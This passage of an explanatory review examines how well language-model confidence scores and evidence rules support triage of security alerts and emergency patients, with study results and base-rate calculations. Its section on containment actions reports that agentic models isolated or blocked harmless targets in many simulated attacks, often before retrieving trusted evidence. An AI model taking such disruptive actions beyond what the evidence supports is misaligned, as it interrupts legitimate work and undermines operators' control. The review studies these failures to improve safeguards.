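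1. The investigator makes up to five searches, then commits to a verdict and cites the records that support it. Ordinary software runs the searches and notes whether each one returned records, found nothing or failed.
2. The challenger sees the verdict and the records but not the investigator's reasoning. It looks for records that contradict the verdict and for missing facts that could change it.
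3. The judge weighs the verdict and the challenge against the records. It either decides the case or orders another round of searches, naming the evidence it needs. After three rounds it must decide.

The standard of proof depends on the verdict. To escalate an alert, the judge must have concrete evidence of malicious activity. To close one, it must have a positive explanation of why the activity is benign, or an investigation complete enough to justify closing. Under the instructions, finding no other signs of an attack is not enough alone, because a missed attack does far more harm than a false alarm. The cost-based threshold is set for the same reason.

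On the same 1,247 alerts, AIDA missed 7 attacks (3.1%) and raised 12 false alarms. It sent 18.4% of alerts to analysts, compared with 10.8% for Direct-Prompt, and cost about 11 cents per alert. It averaged 4.8 searches before closing an alert and 2.3 before escalating one, while the five earlier methods searched about equally in both cases.

### A filter that does better

The study's breakdown of the alerts by detection rule makes this result less impressive. Two rules raised 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the benign ones. Both respond to "400" errors, which a web server returns when it can't handle a request. Without reading any records, a filter that escalated every alert from these two rules and closed the rest would have caught 97.8% of the attacks with no false alarms. It would have caught more attacks than AIDA and raised fewer false alarms.

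Nobody could have known in advance that this filter would work so well. On a real company's website, broken links and faulty software also cause such errors, so the filter might escalate many harmless alerts. The sample contains no harmless alerts from these rules, so we can't tell from it whether AIDA would distinguish them from attacks. AIDA caught 217 of the 220 alerts that came from automated scans of a website for hidden pages or weaknesses, but only one of the five that came from other kinds of attack. Five alerts are too few to support a conclusion about those other attacks, and the 3.1% miss rate mostly measures how well AIDA recognises web scanning.

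The comparison with the five earlier methods is still informative, because they had the same alerts, model and tools and did much worse. Different instructions and a different division of work evidently changed what GPT-4.1 did with the evidence. It is less clear that the challenger and judge were responsible. The researchers also ran partial versions of AIDA on 300 of the alerts, including 54 attacks:

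| Version | Attacks missed | False alarms | Tokens per alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigator alone | 4 | 5 | 6,737 |
| Investigator and challenger | 3 | 9 | 14,589 |
| Investigator and judge | 2 | 4 | 15,383 |
| Full AIDA | 4 | 1 | 36,988 |

The investigator alone missed no more attacks than the full system and used less than a fifth of the tokens. The other two agents mainly reduced false alarms. If a miss counts as more than 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm, the version without a challenger did best, although the differences are too small to be reliable.

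Much of the improvement may therefore come from the investigator's instructions. According to these instructions, the alert's own content may be the only signal for scanning and other single-step events, and finding no related events is not evidence that the alert is benign. The researchers adjusted the instructions using 170 other alerts from the same attack scenario. They do not report testing the earlier methods with the same advice.

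In the main test, the judge overturned 31 of the investigator's verdicts. All 31 were false alarms, so every reversal was correct. The judge never caught an attack that the investigator had marked for closing, and it never ordered a second round of searches. If the stricter standard for closing reduced the number of missed attacks, it did so through the investigator's work rather than the judge's.

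The challenger also rates the strength of its objection from 0 to 1. It gave all seven missed attacks a rating of 0.2 or lower, so a threshold on this score would not have caught them. Four of the seven misses came after at least one search that returned nothing, and three involved log entries that differed from harmless ones only in the time and a process number.

A second scenario had more varied attacks, including password cracking and data theft. AIDA caught 19 of its 20 attack alerts and raised two false alarms among the 317 benign ones. This is encouraging, but with only 20 attacks the true detection rate could be as low as 75%. In the case AIDA missed, the investigator searched for a web address that the attacker had requested only once. The search returned only the original alert, and all three agents agreed to close that alert. Better tests will need better data, but *Can Risk-Based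 Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (2026) found only one existing alert dataset that met its requirements, the one that supplied ALERT-BENCH's labelling method.

### Acting against harmless targets

Some security agents can also isolate a computer, block a web domain or reset an account. These containment actions can stop an attack, but they interrupt legitimate work if they hit the wrong target. *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) tested four models with these powers in 40 simulated attacks each. Whenever the models acted, they correctly identified the real threat. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 also acted against at least one harmless target in 45% of the simulated attacks, and GPT-5.2, which had the highest rate, did so in 82.5%.

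Sonnet's figure is lower partly because it took no containment action in 37.5% of episodes. Of the episodes where it did act, 72% included a harmless target, within the range of 70–83% for the four models. Depending on the model, only 38–54% of containment actions came after the agent had retrieved trusted evidence about the target.

A well-calibrated score for the main verdict would not have prevented these errors, because the main verdict was right. An evidence rule can apply to each action separately, for example by barring the agent from isolating a server until a trusted record links that server to the attack. Barnes did not test such a rule. The setup may have encouraged the agent to act, since every episode contained a real attack and the instructions listed all the containment tools with examples.

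### How much evidence is enough

People who favour scores can accept all this and still reply that "enough evidence" is a threshold too. In one ALERT-BENCH case, AIDA's investigator recommended escalating seven successful logins to one email account within three minutes. The judge closed the alert because there were no failed logins, there was no link to an attack, and the search history was "complete enough". The alert was benign, but an attacker already inside the network with a stolen password could leave the same records, so closing it implicitly relied on an estimate of how likely that was.

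This unstated threshold varies widely between models. *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov, 2026) describes a system that collects log evidence and then asks a model whether there is enough for a verdict. Four models, given the same instructions, were each run 100 times on logs from a harmless period. Claude 3 Haiku closed the alert in 89% of runs and Gemma 3 in 52%, while GPT-5-mini called it uncertain every time. The test covered a single attack scenario with small models, but results varied as much when five open models followed AIDA's procedure on the same 300 alerts, catching between 9% and 100% of the attacks.

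A fixed checklist leaves less to the model's judgment, but someone still has to choose its thresholds. *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) describes a triage system with explicit criteria, such as two logins more than 500 miles apart in too short a time for the journey. If an alert meets none of the criteria, the system classes it as not needing action, even when the reason is insufficient evidence. This is the opposite of AIDA's rule. Compared with a single agent using the same tools, CORTEX reduced the false-positive rate from 24.9% to 14.2% but took 3.4 times as long per alert. The main results don't include the share of attacks missed, the figure such a rule is most likely to worsen.

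Checklists can also be too rigid. *LEGION* (Amouyal, Glick and colleagues, 2026) compared fixed sequences of searches written by experts with GPT-5.5 agents that chose their own searches. The agents found more of the evidence in simulated attacks. But they often missed much of the evidence in slow attacks, such as invoice fraud carried out through ordinary-looking emails over several weeks, and in thefts by insiders, such as an employee who downloads files in bulk before leaving the company. No single record of an insider theft is malicious, so it is hard to specify in advance which facts would rule one out.

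The agents' evidence wasn't always sound either. Of the network addresses, web domains and other items they reported as signs of an attack, 28–39% were unrelated to it. The value of requiring agents to cite evidence therefore depends on how well that evidence is checked.

An evidence rule also has an error rate that someone must measure. AIDA closed 1,017 alerts in the main test, and seven of them (0.7%) were attacks. A team would have to send analysts a random sample of closed alerts to find the error rate for its own queue, just as it would for a score. It could also rank several evidence rules from strict to loose and use Learn-then-Test to certify one.

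ALERT-BENCH also hasn't shown that evidence rules beat scores. Direct-Prompt missed 91 attacks but raised only one false alarm, so its bar for escalating was very high. A lower threshold on a confidence score might have caught many more attacks without raising too many false alarms, but the study doesn't report testing this.

A team could use both by having its software close an alert only when it has certain facts and the corrected score is high. The evidence requirement would stop some of the confident errors that no threshold can catch, because a missing fact would keep the alert open at any score. But each extra requirement leaves more alerts for people to review. If five required records are each available for 90% of harmless alerts, independently of one another, the system can close at most 59% of those alerts.

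## Whether confidence matches accuracy in real triage

The worse a model's own confidence scores are, the more a correction, a judge or an evidence rule has to fix. A light correction may be enough if stated confidence already tracks accuracy on real cases, but no correction will help much if right and wrong verdicts get nearly the same scores. The largest tests come from emergency departments, where staff record a triage level for every patient, so researchers can compare a model's verdicts with those levels.

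### Agreement with nurses and doctors

Benning and colleagues used all 16,107 adult walk-in visits to a German university hospital's emergency department between October 2023 and February 2024. Sixteen language models each assigned every visit an ESI level based on the complaint, vital signs and other details recorded at triage. The researchers compared these levels with the nurses'.

Benning and colleagues measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It weights each error by the square of its size, so an error of two levels counts four times as much as an error of one. The models' kappas ranged from 0.18 to 0.75. At 0.18, the total squared error is only 18% smaller than if the model's levels had been assigned to the patients at random. Only a structured prompt that took the model through the triage step by step came close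 to the agreement reported between human raters. Benning and colleagues conclude that this kind of prompting seems to matter more than a model's size or architecture.

The expected calibration error (ECE) of the models' stated confidence ranged from 0.099 to 0.355, and most models were systematically overconfident. At an ECE of 0.355, a model that claimed 85% confidence on average would have matched the nurse only about half the time. Even the lowest ECE is an average gap of about ten points between confidence and accuracy, which is far too large for a team that wants to act only on verdicts that are 98% certain.

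When the researchers ran the same cases again, the output varied substantially in 23% of them, so a patient near a threshold could be assigned to either side of it by chance. Such variation can also reveal overconfidence without any labels. If a model assigns a patient level 2 on one run and level 3 on the next, with 90% confidence both times, at most one verdict is right, so its average confidence across the two runs is at least 40 percentage points too high.

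The models also had to decide whether each patient belonged in the emergency department or an urgent care practice, the closest equivalent in this hospital to closing an alert. No model had a kappa above 0.30.

Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues (2026), in *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, tested seven models on 39,375 visits to a hospital in Thessaloniki, where 25 emergency physicians had assigned the ESI levels. All the models got the same prompt, with the patient's age and symptoms and any vital signs on record:

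| Model | Weighted kappa | Same level as the physician | Average lean towards urgency (levels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 0.467 | 59.4% | 0.22 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.465 | 43.6% | 0.38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.402 | 48.0% | 0.46 |
| Qwen 3 | 0.304 | 36.7% | 0.67 |
| Grok 4.0 | 0.261 | 34.2% | 0.74 |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 0.258 | 39.5% | 0.26 |
| GPT-5 Instant | 0.176 | 40.1% | 0.15 |

DeepSeek and Gemini have almost the same kappa, but DeepSeek chose the physician's exact level far more often. DeepSeek's figures leave out almost one patient in ten because its output for them was invalid. Nedos and colleagues didn't collect confidence scores, but calibrated scores would have averaged the same as each model's exact-match rate, which was 59% for DeepSeek and 34% for Grok. Any of these models that routinely reported 80% confidence would have been overconfident by at least 20 points.

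All seven models leaned towards overtriage on average. GPT-5 Instant leaned least, but it also had the lowest kappa, so its small average came from large errors in both directions that cancelled out. When asked separately whether patients needed admission, it identified fewer than 25% of those the physicians admitted and wrongly flagged about 15% of the others. GPT-5 Thinking also missed more admissions than it wrongly predicted. Qwen erred the other way, catching about 79% of admissions but flagging about 43% of the patients who went home. Claude Sonnet 4 was the most balanced, catching about 75% of admissions and wrongly flagging about 24% of the other patients. Newer models have replaced most of these, but a small average error can still hide large individual errors.

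### Overconfidence and poor discrimination

A model can be overconfident, have poor discrimination, or both. A correction fitted to past cases can fix only the overconfidence.

Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions*, measured both in 12 models, all now superseded. The models answered 655 questions from medical licensing exams, each in three wordings, and divided 100% of confidence among the four options. These are the results for five of them:

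| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.0% | 69.7% | 70.5% | 67.4% |
| GPT-4o | 73.8% | 63.0% | 64.4% | 59.0% |
| GPT-4 | 66.0% | 84.1% | 84.5% | 83.3% |
| Qwen2-72B | 57.8% | 57.7% | 58.6% | 56.5% |
| Qwen2-7B | 46.0% | 75.5% | 74.4% | 76.4% |

Qwen2-7B was overconfident by about 30 points, and GPT-4o was underconfident by about 11. Qwen2-72B's average confidence matched its accuracy almost exactly, but its confidence was only two points higher when it was right than when it was wrong, which makes the score nearly useless for choosing which answers to check.

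Omar and colleagues summarise the differences in confidence between right and wrong answers as 0.6 to 5.4 points, with GPT-4o's the largest. But in their detailed results, Llama-3-70B had a difference of 5.9 points, and four of the weaker models, including Qwen2-7B, were slightly more confident when they were wrong.

GPT-4o's scores varied too much for a difference of a few points to separate right answers from wrong ones reliably. If every wrong answer scored 70% and every right one 73%, a threshold between them would separate the two perfectly, but the scores had a standard deviation of about 15 points. If they followed bell curves with the reported averages and spreads, a right answer would outscore a wrong one only about 60% of the time, an AUROC of 0.60.

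The more accurate models tended to be less confident, with a correlation of −0.40. A system that consults several models and follows the most confident one would therefore tend to follow the less accurate ones.

More recent open models have both faults on questions about medical images. In *Adapt or Calibrate?*, Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi (2026) asked five of them to rate their own answers from 0 to 100. Across three sets of questions, the ratings had an ECE of 0.30 to 0.47 and an AUROC of 0.56 to 0.63. They then used Learn-then-Test to look for a self-rating threshold that would keep the error rate among accepted answers below 20%, a very loose limit, but found none for the five models together on any of the three sets.

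Other scores did better, but they didn't rank in the order of their ECE. On a set of questions about X-rays and other scans, the best-calibrated score had an ECE of 0.031 and could certify 7.6% of the answers. Average token entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, certified 11.5% even though it isn't a probability. Automatic decisions require few errors among the highest scores, and neither ECE nor AUROC measures that directly. The choice of model also matters, since the best score certified about half of the answers for each of the three most accurate models taken alone.

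Overconfidence also depends on how hard the cases are. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that commercial models were overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones. This happens when confidence varies less than accuracy does. A team that tests a model mostly on easy alerts will therefore overestimate how reliable its confidence scores are on hard ones. In the same study, reasoning models gave more finely graded confidence.

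Raw scores aren't always this poor. In the lung-nodule study, Gemini's stated confidence ranked the cases well and had an ECE of only 0.085 before correction, though that test was easier than real screening. But when Khanna and colleagues used an untrained judge, recall at high confidence fell to zero.

### Confidence when information is missing

Triage records are often incomplete. A patient may be unable to describe the pain, or a log may not cover the relevant hour. A useful confidence score should fall when that happens.

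*When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) tested AI confidence on 500 questions from Indian medical entrance exams. The researchers first added warnings, such as "Some clinical details may be incomplete", to otherwise unchanged questions. The warnings made little difference to accuracy or confidence, and the paper treats the steady confidence as a failure to register uncertainty. This seems too harsh, because the questions were no harder to answer and a well-calibrated model's confidence should have stayed the same. With the strongest warning, GPT-5 was right 83.6% of the time and its average confidence was 79.8%, so lowering its confidence would have made its calibration worse.

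Their second test is more informative. They removed the right answer from each question and replaced it with the option "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer", which then counted as the only correct choice:

| Model | Accuracy on normal questions | Confidence on normal questions | Chose "insufficient information" | Confidence after the removal | Wrong with confidence above 80% |
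|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.8% | 80.9% | 19.2% | 69.1% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 90.9% | 38.2% | 86.3% | 42.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.6% | 90.1% | 36.8% | 87.1% | 42.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 49.8% | 98.7% | 23.8% | 99.8% | 76.0% |

GPT-5 was well calibrated on the normal questions, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.040. When information was removed from the questions, its accuracy fell by 64 points but its confidence fell by only 12, leaving confidence 50 points above accuracy. Good calibration on complete cases is therefore weak evidence of good calibration on incomplete ones.

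GPT-5 chose "insufficient information" only half as often as GPT-4o did, but its confidence was a better warning of errors. Only 23% of its wrong answers had a confidence above 80%, compared with 69% of GPT-4o's. A threshold at 80% would have caught most of GPT-5's errors, even though the model seldom chose to abstain. This is another reason to set the threshold in software rather than rely on the model to abstain.

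Unlike a real incomplete record, each test question still contained all its clinical details, so a model able to produce the correct answer could also detect that it was missing from the list. That made "insufficient information" an odd description of the problem, and some models may have picked the nearest remaining option instead. The results apply most directly to triage systems with a fixed list of verdicts, when a case fits none of them. To imitate an incomplete record, researchers would have to remove facts such as the patient's blood pressure.

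Khanmohammadi and colleagues came closer to this by replacing the images in their questions. With a blank image, the models lost 61% of their correct answers, so they did need the pictures. But some answers stayed the same even when they swapped the medical image for an unrelated photograph. Such an answer can't have depended much on the image, so a good confidence score should be lower for it. On the largest set of questions, the only score that was lower for these answers was the probability the model gave to its own answer being correct. The four scores from trained probes, which read a model's internal state, were no lower. Missing evidence similarly had too little effect on the verdicts of the ALERT-BENCH agents that closed alerts after empty searches.

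### When experts disagree about the right answer

All these figures depend on what counts as a right answer, which was the nurse's triage level in the German study and the physician's in the Greek one. If those labels contain errors, even a perfectly calibrated model can look overconfident.

Suppose a model marks 1,000 alerts as benign or malicious with 90% confidence, and 900 of its verdicts are correct. The analysts who label the alerts are right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent of the model's. The model and the analysts will both be right on 720 alerts and both be wrong on 20. The verdicts therefore match the labels 74% of the time, and the model appears overconfident by 16 points. A correction fitted to these labels would make its confidence scores less accurate.

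Shared mistakes have the opposite effect and hide overconfidence. A model that learned to copy the same analysts perfectly would match every label, so 100% confidence would look perfectly calibrated even though only 80% of its verdicts would be right.

Some of the overconfidence in the German study could therefore come from the nurses' errors. If nurses were right only 59% of the time, as in the studies cited by the *Emergency Severity Index Handbook*, a flawless model would match them on 59% of patients. If that model were 100% confident in every verdict, its ECE would be 0.41, worse than that of any of the 16 models. The true effect is probably smaller, since the German hospital used specialised nurses with a structured decision support system. Without a second opinion on each patient, it is hard to tell how much smaller.

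*AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026) contains 914 cases from patient messages, online forums and written case descriptions. The task is to choose between staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24–48 hours and going to an emergency department now. The researchers reused existing labels for 247 cases. Five emergency physicians, drawn from a panel of 20, rated each of the other 667.

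The physicians disagreed widely on 217 of those 667 cases, or about a third. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. It was 0.863 for the cases they classed as clear and 0.041 for the ambiguous ones. Part of that difference arises because they sorted the cases by how much the physicians disagreed. Still, for the ambiguous cases, knowing one emergency physician's rating barely helped predict another's.

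When physicians disagree about a case, the right confidence depends on how the answer key was made. Suppose three of every five physicians would say "within weeks" and the other two "within 24–48 hours", and a model returns "within weeks" with 95% confidence. If the key is the majority view, the verdict is right. If the key is the opinion of whoever was on duty, the verdict will match it only 60% of the time, and the model is overconfident by 35 points. Hospital records usually have the second kind of key, since they hold one person's label for each patient.

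The most useful output for an ambiguous case would be probabilities that reflect the split among experts. Linzmayer and colleagues ran each of 12 models five times per case and compared the spread of its answers with the spread of the physicians' ratings. No model matched the physicians closely, and the models' answers were generally more concentrated. A confidence score based on agreement between runs would therefore tend to be too high when experts are divided.

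Models may be better at explaining a disagreement than at settling it. The researchers showed GPT-5.4 the physicians' ratings and asked it to identify the source of the disagreement and choose a level. A physician then reviewed 20 of the most disputed cases. The reviewer rated the model's account of the uncertainty 4.75 out of 5 on average, but agreed with its chosen level in only 10 cases. Agreement with the panel's median was lower, at 6 cases. This was a small test with one reviewer, and the model had seen where the physicians disagreed. But it suggests a short description of what is in doubt could help a nurse more than a percentage.

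Disagreement among experts doesn't account for all the errors. On the 527 clear cases with a single correct level, accuracy ranged from 53.3% for Llama 3.3 70B to 85.3% for Claude Opus 4.7. Models with similar accuracy could also carry very different risks. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 79.3% of the time and GPT-5-mini 78.0%, so calibrated scores would average almost the same for both. But Gemini rated urgency too low in 2.5% of cases, compared with 16.5% for GPT-5-mini. A single confidence figure can't show this difference, which is another reason to ask for a probability for each level.

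Every model also undertriaged more when it replied in ordinary conversation instead of choosing a triage level. Claude Opus 4.7's undertriage rate rose from 7.1% to 25.6%. In emergencies, the replies often suggested calling a doctor first and listed the reasons to go to hospital further down. A confidence score calibrated for the chosen level may therefore not apply to the written advice beside it.

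A label that all the experts agree on can be wrong, because they may all tend to make the same mistake. Nedos and colleagues cite research in which Black and Hispanic patients often received less urgent triage levels than White patients. A model could reproduce that gap and still be perfectly calibrated to the labels. The study by Nedos and colleagues didn't follow patients after triage, so it can't show whether a model or a physician was right when they disagreed.

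Checking against outcomes such as death or intensive care would help, but triage affects those outcomes too. If a patient with a dangerous infection gets high priority, prompt treatment may prevent the outcome that would have shown the priority was right.

### Security verdicts

Security researchers can avoid some of these problems by launching the attacks themselves. Rieger, Shah and colleagues (2026) did this in a small simulated company network for *Possibilities and limitations of using large language models (LLMs) for alert classification*. They collected 104 alerts from attacks and 74 false alarms from normal activity, then asked eight models whether each alert was real and what priority it should have. The models, which included GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, are no longer current.

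The models were right about whether an alert was real 60–82% of the time, but chose the correct priority from four levels only 19–50% of the time. Calling every alert "low" would have given the correct priority 76% of the time. Among the 30 alerts that should have been high or critical, GPT-4.1 rated 16 too low. Olmo 3 rated all 30 high or critical, but did the same for 83% of the other alerts.

The priority results are not as bad as they look, because answers were scored against the priorities that Wazuh, the detection software, had assigned by rule. Wazuh rated 136 alerts "low", and only 74 alerts were false alarms, so at least 62 of the 104 attack alerts must have been rated low. A model that gave one of these a high priority was marked wrong, though many analysts might have agreed with it. Rieger and colleagues chose this standard because it is objective and reproducible, but it measures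 agreement with Wazuh rather than good judgment about urgency.

The labels for whether an alert is real are more trustworthy. On these, a linear support vector machine, a conventional classifier that needs little compute, was right 88% of the time. It had the advantage of training on other alerts from the same set, while the language models got only a short instruction.

Few studies publish calibration figures for security verdicts. The available figures are mostly for phishing and insecure code, and figures for malware are especially hard to find. Rieger and colleagues report no confidence scores, ALERT-BENCH mainly reports missed attacks and false alarms, and CrowdStrike's study gives precision and recall but no calibration error.

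*An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) had three models write code and estimate the probability that it was secure. All three were overconfident, and making their output more or less random hardly changed this. Gemini-2.0-Flash had a 17.5% rate of what the study calls "False Trust", meaning insecure code that a model scored as at least 80% likely to be secure. A team that reviewed only code with lower scores would miss these cases. The models were judging code they had just written, so the result may not apply to reports of vulnerabilities in other people's software.

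For phishing, Malik, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *JEV vs. LLMs*, compared Jev with three language models on 1,500 emails, about half of them phishing. They converted each verdict and its confidence into a probability of phishing and compared that with the labels:

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13 | 79.7% | 0.159 | 0.170 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 78.9% | 0.162 | 0.176 |
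| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 76.2% | 0.183 | 0.201 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 72.8% | 0.218 | 0.232 |

Giving every email a 50% probability of phishing would have produced a Brier score of 0.25, only slightly worse than Llama's. Jev did best, but its ECE was far above the 0.028 that the Bonn researchers measured for the same type of question on public datasets. Jev caught 98% of the phishing emails but wrongly flagged about 290 of the 760 legitimate ones.

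These are weak data for judging the models. The models saw only each email's sender, its subject line and a few facts such as the number of spelling mistakes, not its text. The emails came from a public collection with no record of how its contributor had labelled them. Malik and colleagues also ran each model only once, so the small difference between Jev and Nemotron may be due to chance.

Ganiuly and Smaiyl (2025), in *Trustworthiness Calibration Framework for Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models*, gave models the full text of emails from five collections and reported much lower calibration errors, with an ECE of 0.030 for GPT-4 and 0.034 for Llama-3-8B. But they measured these after temperature scaling on labelled emails, so the figures don't describe the models' raw confidence scores. The task was also easy enough that GPT-4 was right 96.6% of the time, so it would have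 had an ECE of only 0.034 even if it had claimed 100% confidence in every verdict.

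## How base rates change what a score means

About half of the emails in the phishing comparison were phishing, and 58% of the alerts in the simulated company network came from attacks. Researchers build test sets like these because they need enough attacks to measure how many a model catches. Attacks are much rarer in most live queues, so a model with the same error rates will produce many more wrong "malicious" verdicts for each right one. The meaning of a score therefore depends on the base rate, the share of cases in the stream that truly belong to a class.

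### Why rare attacks make alarms hard to believe

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about programs that search computer logs for signs of an attack. He begins with a medical test for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. The test is right for 99% of people with the disease and 99% of people without it. In a population of a million, 100 people are ill and 99 of them test positive, but so do 9,999 healthy people. Someone who tests positive therefore has only about a 1% chance of being ill. The base-rate fallacy is to judge that chance from the test's 99% accuracy and ignore how rare the disease is.

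Bayes' rule turns this counting into a formula. Let b be the base rate of attacks, d the share of attacks that raise an alarm, and f the share of harmless events that raise one (the false alarm rate). Attacks with an alarm make up b × d of all events, and harmless events with an alarm make up (1 − b) × f. The precision of the alarms is the first share divided by the sum of the two:

P(attack, given an alarm) = b × d / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

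The rule is simpler in odds:

odds of an attack after an alarm = b / (1 − b) × d / f

The last fraction, d / f, is the likelihood ratio, the factor by which an alarm multiplies the odds. For the medical test this ratio is 99, but the odds start at 1 to 9,999.

Axelsson applies this to a small computer installation that writes a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which affects ten records. The base rate is then 0.00002. If the detector catches every intrusion and has a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, 66% of its alarms are real. If it catches only 70% of intrusions, 58% are still real. But with a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, only 2% of the alarms are real, even with perfect detection. The false alarm rate therefore matters far more than the detection rate. When the detector raises no alarm, it is almost always right, because 99.998% of the records have nothing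 to do with an intrusion.

Security researchers have continued to commit the base-rate fallacy. The detector in *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) looked for attackers' commands among ordinary ones and produced far more false positives than its developers expected. They later traced this to the fallacy. In *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022), Erbacher found that the field still had no clear idea of what counts as a low false alarm rate.

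A triage model usually works on alerts that a detector has already raised, so the base rate in its queue is the detector's precision. In Axelsson's installation, the queue would be 66% attacks with the better detector and 2% with the worse one. A security team that makes its detectors more sensitive can therefore make the triage model's "malicious" verdicts much less reliable without changing the model.

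### Claude Opus 4.6 at other base rates

Khanna and colleagues published enough figures to calculate this effect for a language model. In their sample of 1,000 detections, about 61% of them malicious, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly labeled 47.0% of the malicious detections and 97.2% of the benign ones. Its false alarm rate was therefore 2.8%, and its likelihood ratio was about 17.

The table applies those error rates to 10,000 alerts at different base rates. The 61% row reproduces the reported precision, and the other rows are a calculation, not a test result:

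| Share of alerts that are malicious | Attacks caught | Harmless alerts flagged | "Malicious" verdicts that are right | "Benign" verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 61% (the test sample) | 2,867 | 109 | 96% | 54% |
| 5% | 235 | 266 | 47% | 97.2% |
| 1% | 47 | 277 | 14.5% | 99.5% |
| 0.1% | 5 | 280 | 1.7% | 99.95% |

As the base rate falls, a "malicious" verdict goes from nearly certain to probably wrong. Opus misses 53% of the attacks in every row, but its "benign" verdict seems to get better because attacks become so rare that closing them barely affects the percentage. At any base rate below about 3.6%, the "benign" verdict would meet the 98% precision that the CrowdStrike analysts wanted before closing alerts. At a 1% base rate, though, it only lowers the chance of an attack from 1% to about 0.55%.

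The calculation assumes that Opus would make errors at the same rates when malicious alerts are rarer. If a live queue contains many obviously harmless alerts that the labelled sample lacks, the false alarm rate would be lower and "malicious" verdicts would be more reliable than the table shows.

Base rates also affect which model a team should choose. *TRIAGE-CPG* (2026) tested language models on 300 malware programs and 300 benign ones, with "malicious", "suspicious" and "benign" as the possible verdicts. Gemma 4 26B called 88% of the malware malicious, compared with 65% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But Gemini cleared 93.7% of the benign programs, while Gemma's specificity was 37%. At these rates, if 1% of 10,000 files were malware, Gemma would call about 23 more of the malware files malicious than Gemini would, but it would leave at least 6,200 harmless files uncleared, compared with about 620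 for Gemini. Gemma's extra detections are more likely to be worth the false alarms when malware is as common as it was in the test set.

Hospitals have the same problem with rare emergencies. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (Bulgakov and Turchin, 2026) reports that cardiac arrest occurs in about 1–4% of adult hospital stays. If a warning system caught 80% of these patients and gave false alarms for 5% of the others, its alarms would be right 40% of the time in a hospital with a 4% rate and 14% of the time in one with a 1% rate.

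### Correcting a score for a new base rate

The odds form of Bayes' rule also shows how to repair a score. A calibrated score already combines the old base rate with the evidence in the case, so a team can divide out the old odds and multiply in the new ones:

corrected odds = odds of the score × (new base-rate odds / old base-rate odds)

Suppose a model is calibrated on a balanced sample, where the base-rate odds of malice are 1 to 1. It gives an alert a 0.90 probability of malice, which is odds of 9 to 1. If only 1% of the live queue is malicious, the base-rate odds there are 1 to 99, and the alert's corrected odds are 9 to 99, a probability of about 0.08.

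At that base rate, a score of 0.50 is corrected to 0.01 and a score of 0.67 to 0.02. With a 2% threshold for closing alerts, a team could close some that the model had originally rated as more likely malicious than not. An alert would need an original score of 0.9989 to have a corrected score of 0.90.

The correction matters in the other direction too. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem, 2026) describes a bank that sends a customer's message to a person whenever its model is less than 90% confident. Complaints normally make up one message in ten, but after a service outage they make up four in ten. The odds that any given message is a complaint should then be six times as high. If the model is 95% confident that a message isn't a complaint, the corrected figure is 76%, so a person should read the message, but without the correction the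 system handles it automatically.

With more than two possible verdicts, the method multiplies each verdict's probability by the ratio of its new base rate to its old one, then rescales the results to sum to 1. With two verdicts, it shifts all the log-odds by the same amount, so it is a special case of Platt scaling.

The formula is exact only under a pure prior shift, where the proportions of the classes change but the mix of cases within each class stays the same. An increase in the usual kind of phishing would meet this condition, but a wave of phishing that uses a new trick would not, because the model's typical score for a phishing email would change too.

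### Estimating the new base rate without labels

A team often doesn't know the new base rate. Expectation-maximisation (EM) estimates it from the model's own scores, without labels. Iqbal and colleagues use a version from a 2002 paper by Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker. It alternates between two steps:

1. Correct every original score using the current estimate of the base rate.
2. Average the corrected scores, and use that average as the next estimate.

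A model calibrated on a balanced sample might give every alert a score of either 0.9 or 0.1. In a new queue of 1,000 alerts, 180 get 0.9 and 820 get 0.1. The average score, 24.4%, is the first estimate of how much of the queue is malicious. Correcting the scores for that rate turns 0.9 into 0.74 and 0.1 into 0.03, and their average is 16.2%. Correcting the original scores again with each new average gives 13.2%, then 11.7%, and the estimate eventually settles at 10%. At that rate, the 0.9 scores become 0.50 and the 0.1 scores become about 0.012, which implies 90 attacks in the first group and 10 in the second.

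This works because the model's original scores were right for the balanced sample. When attacks are very rare, a small error in the scores can make the estimated base rate badly wrong. Suppose the true base rate is 1%, and 12% of harmless alerts get the high score instead of the expected 10%. EM will attribute the extra high scores to attacks and estimate a base rate of 3.5%. If only 8% of harmless alerts get the high score, the estimate and every corrected score will fall towards zero, and a system that closes alerts based on those scores would close all of them.

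### The missing starting point of a language model

Both methods need an old base rate to divide out. For a classifier trained on labelled cases, that rate is the mix of classes in the training data. A zero-shot language model works from instructions alone, with no training on examples of the task. It may have picked up some expectation about how common attacks are, but nobody can look it up.

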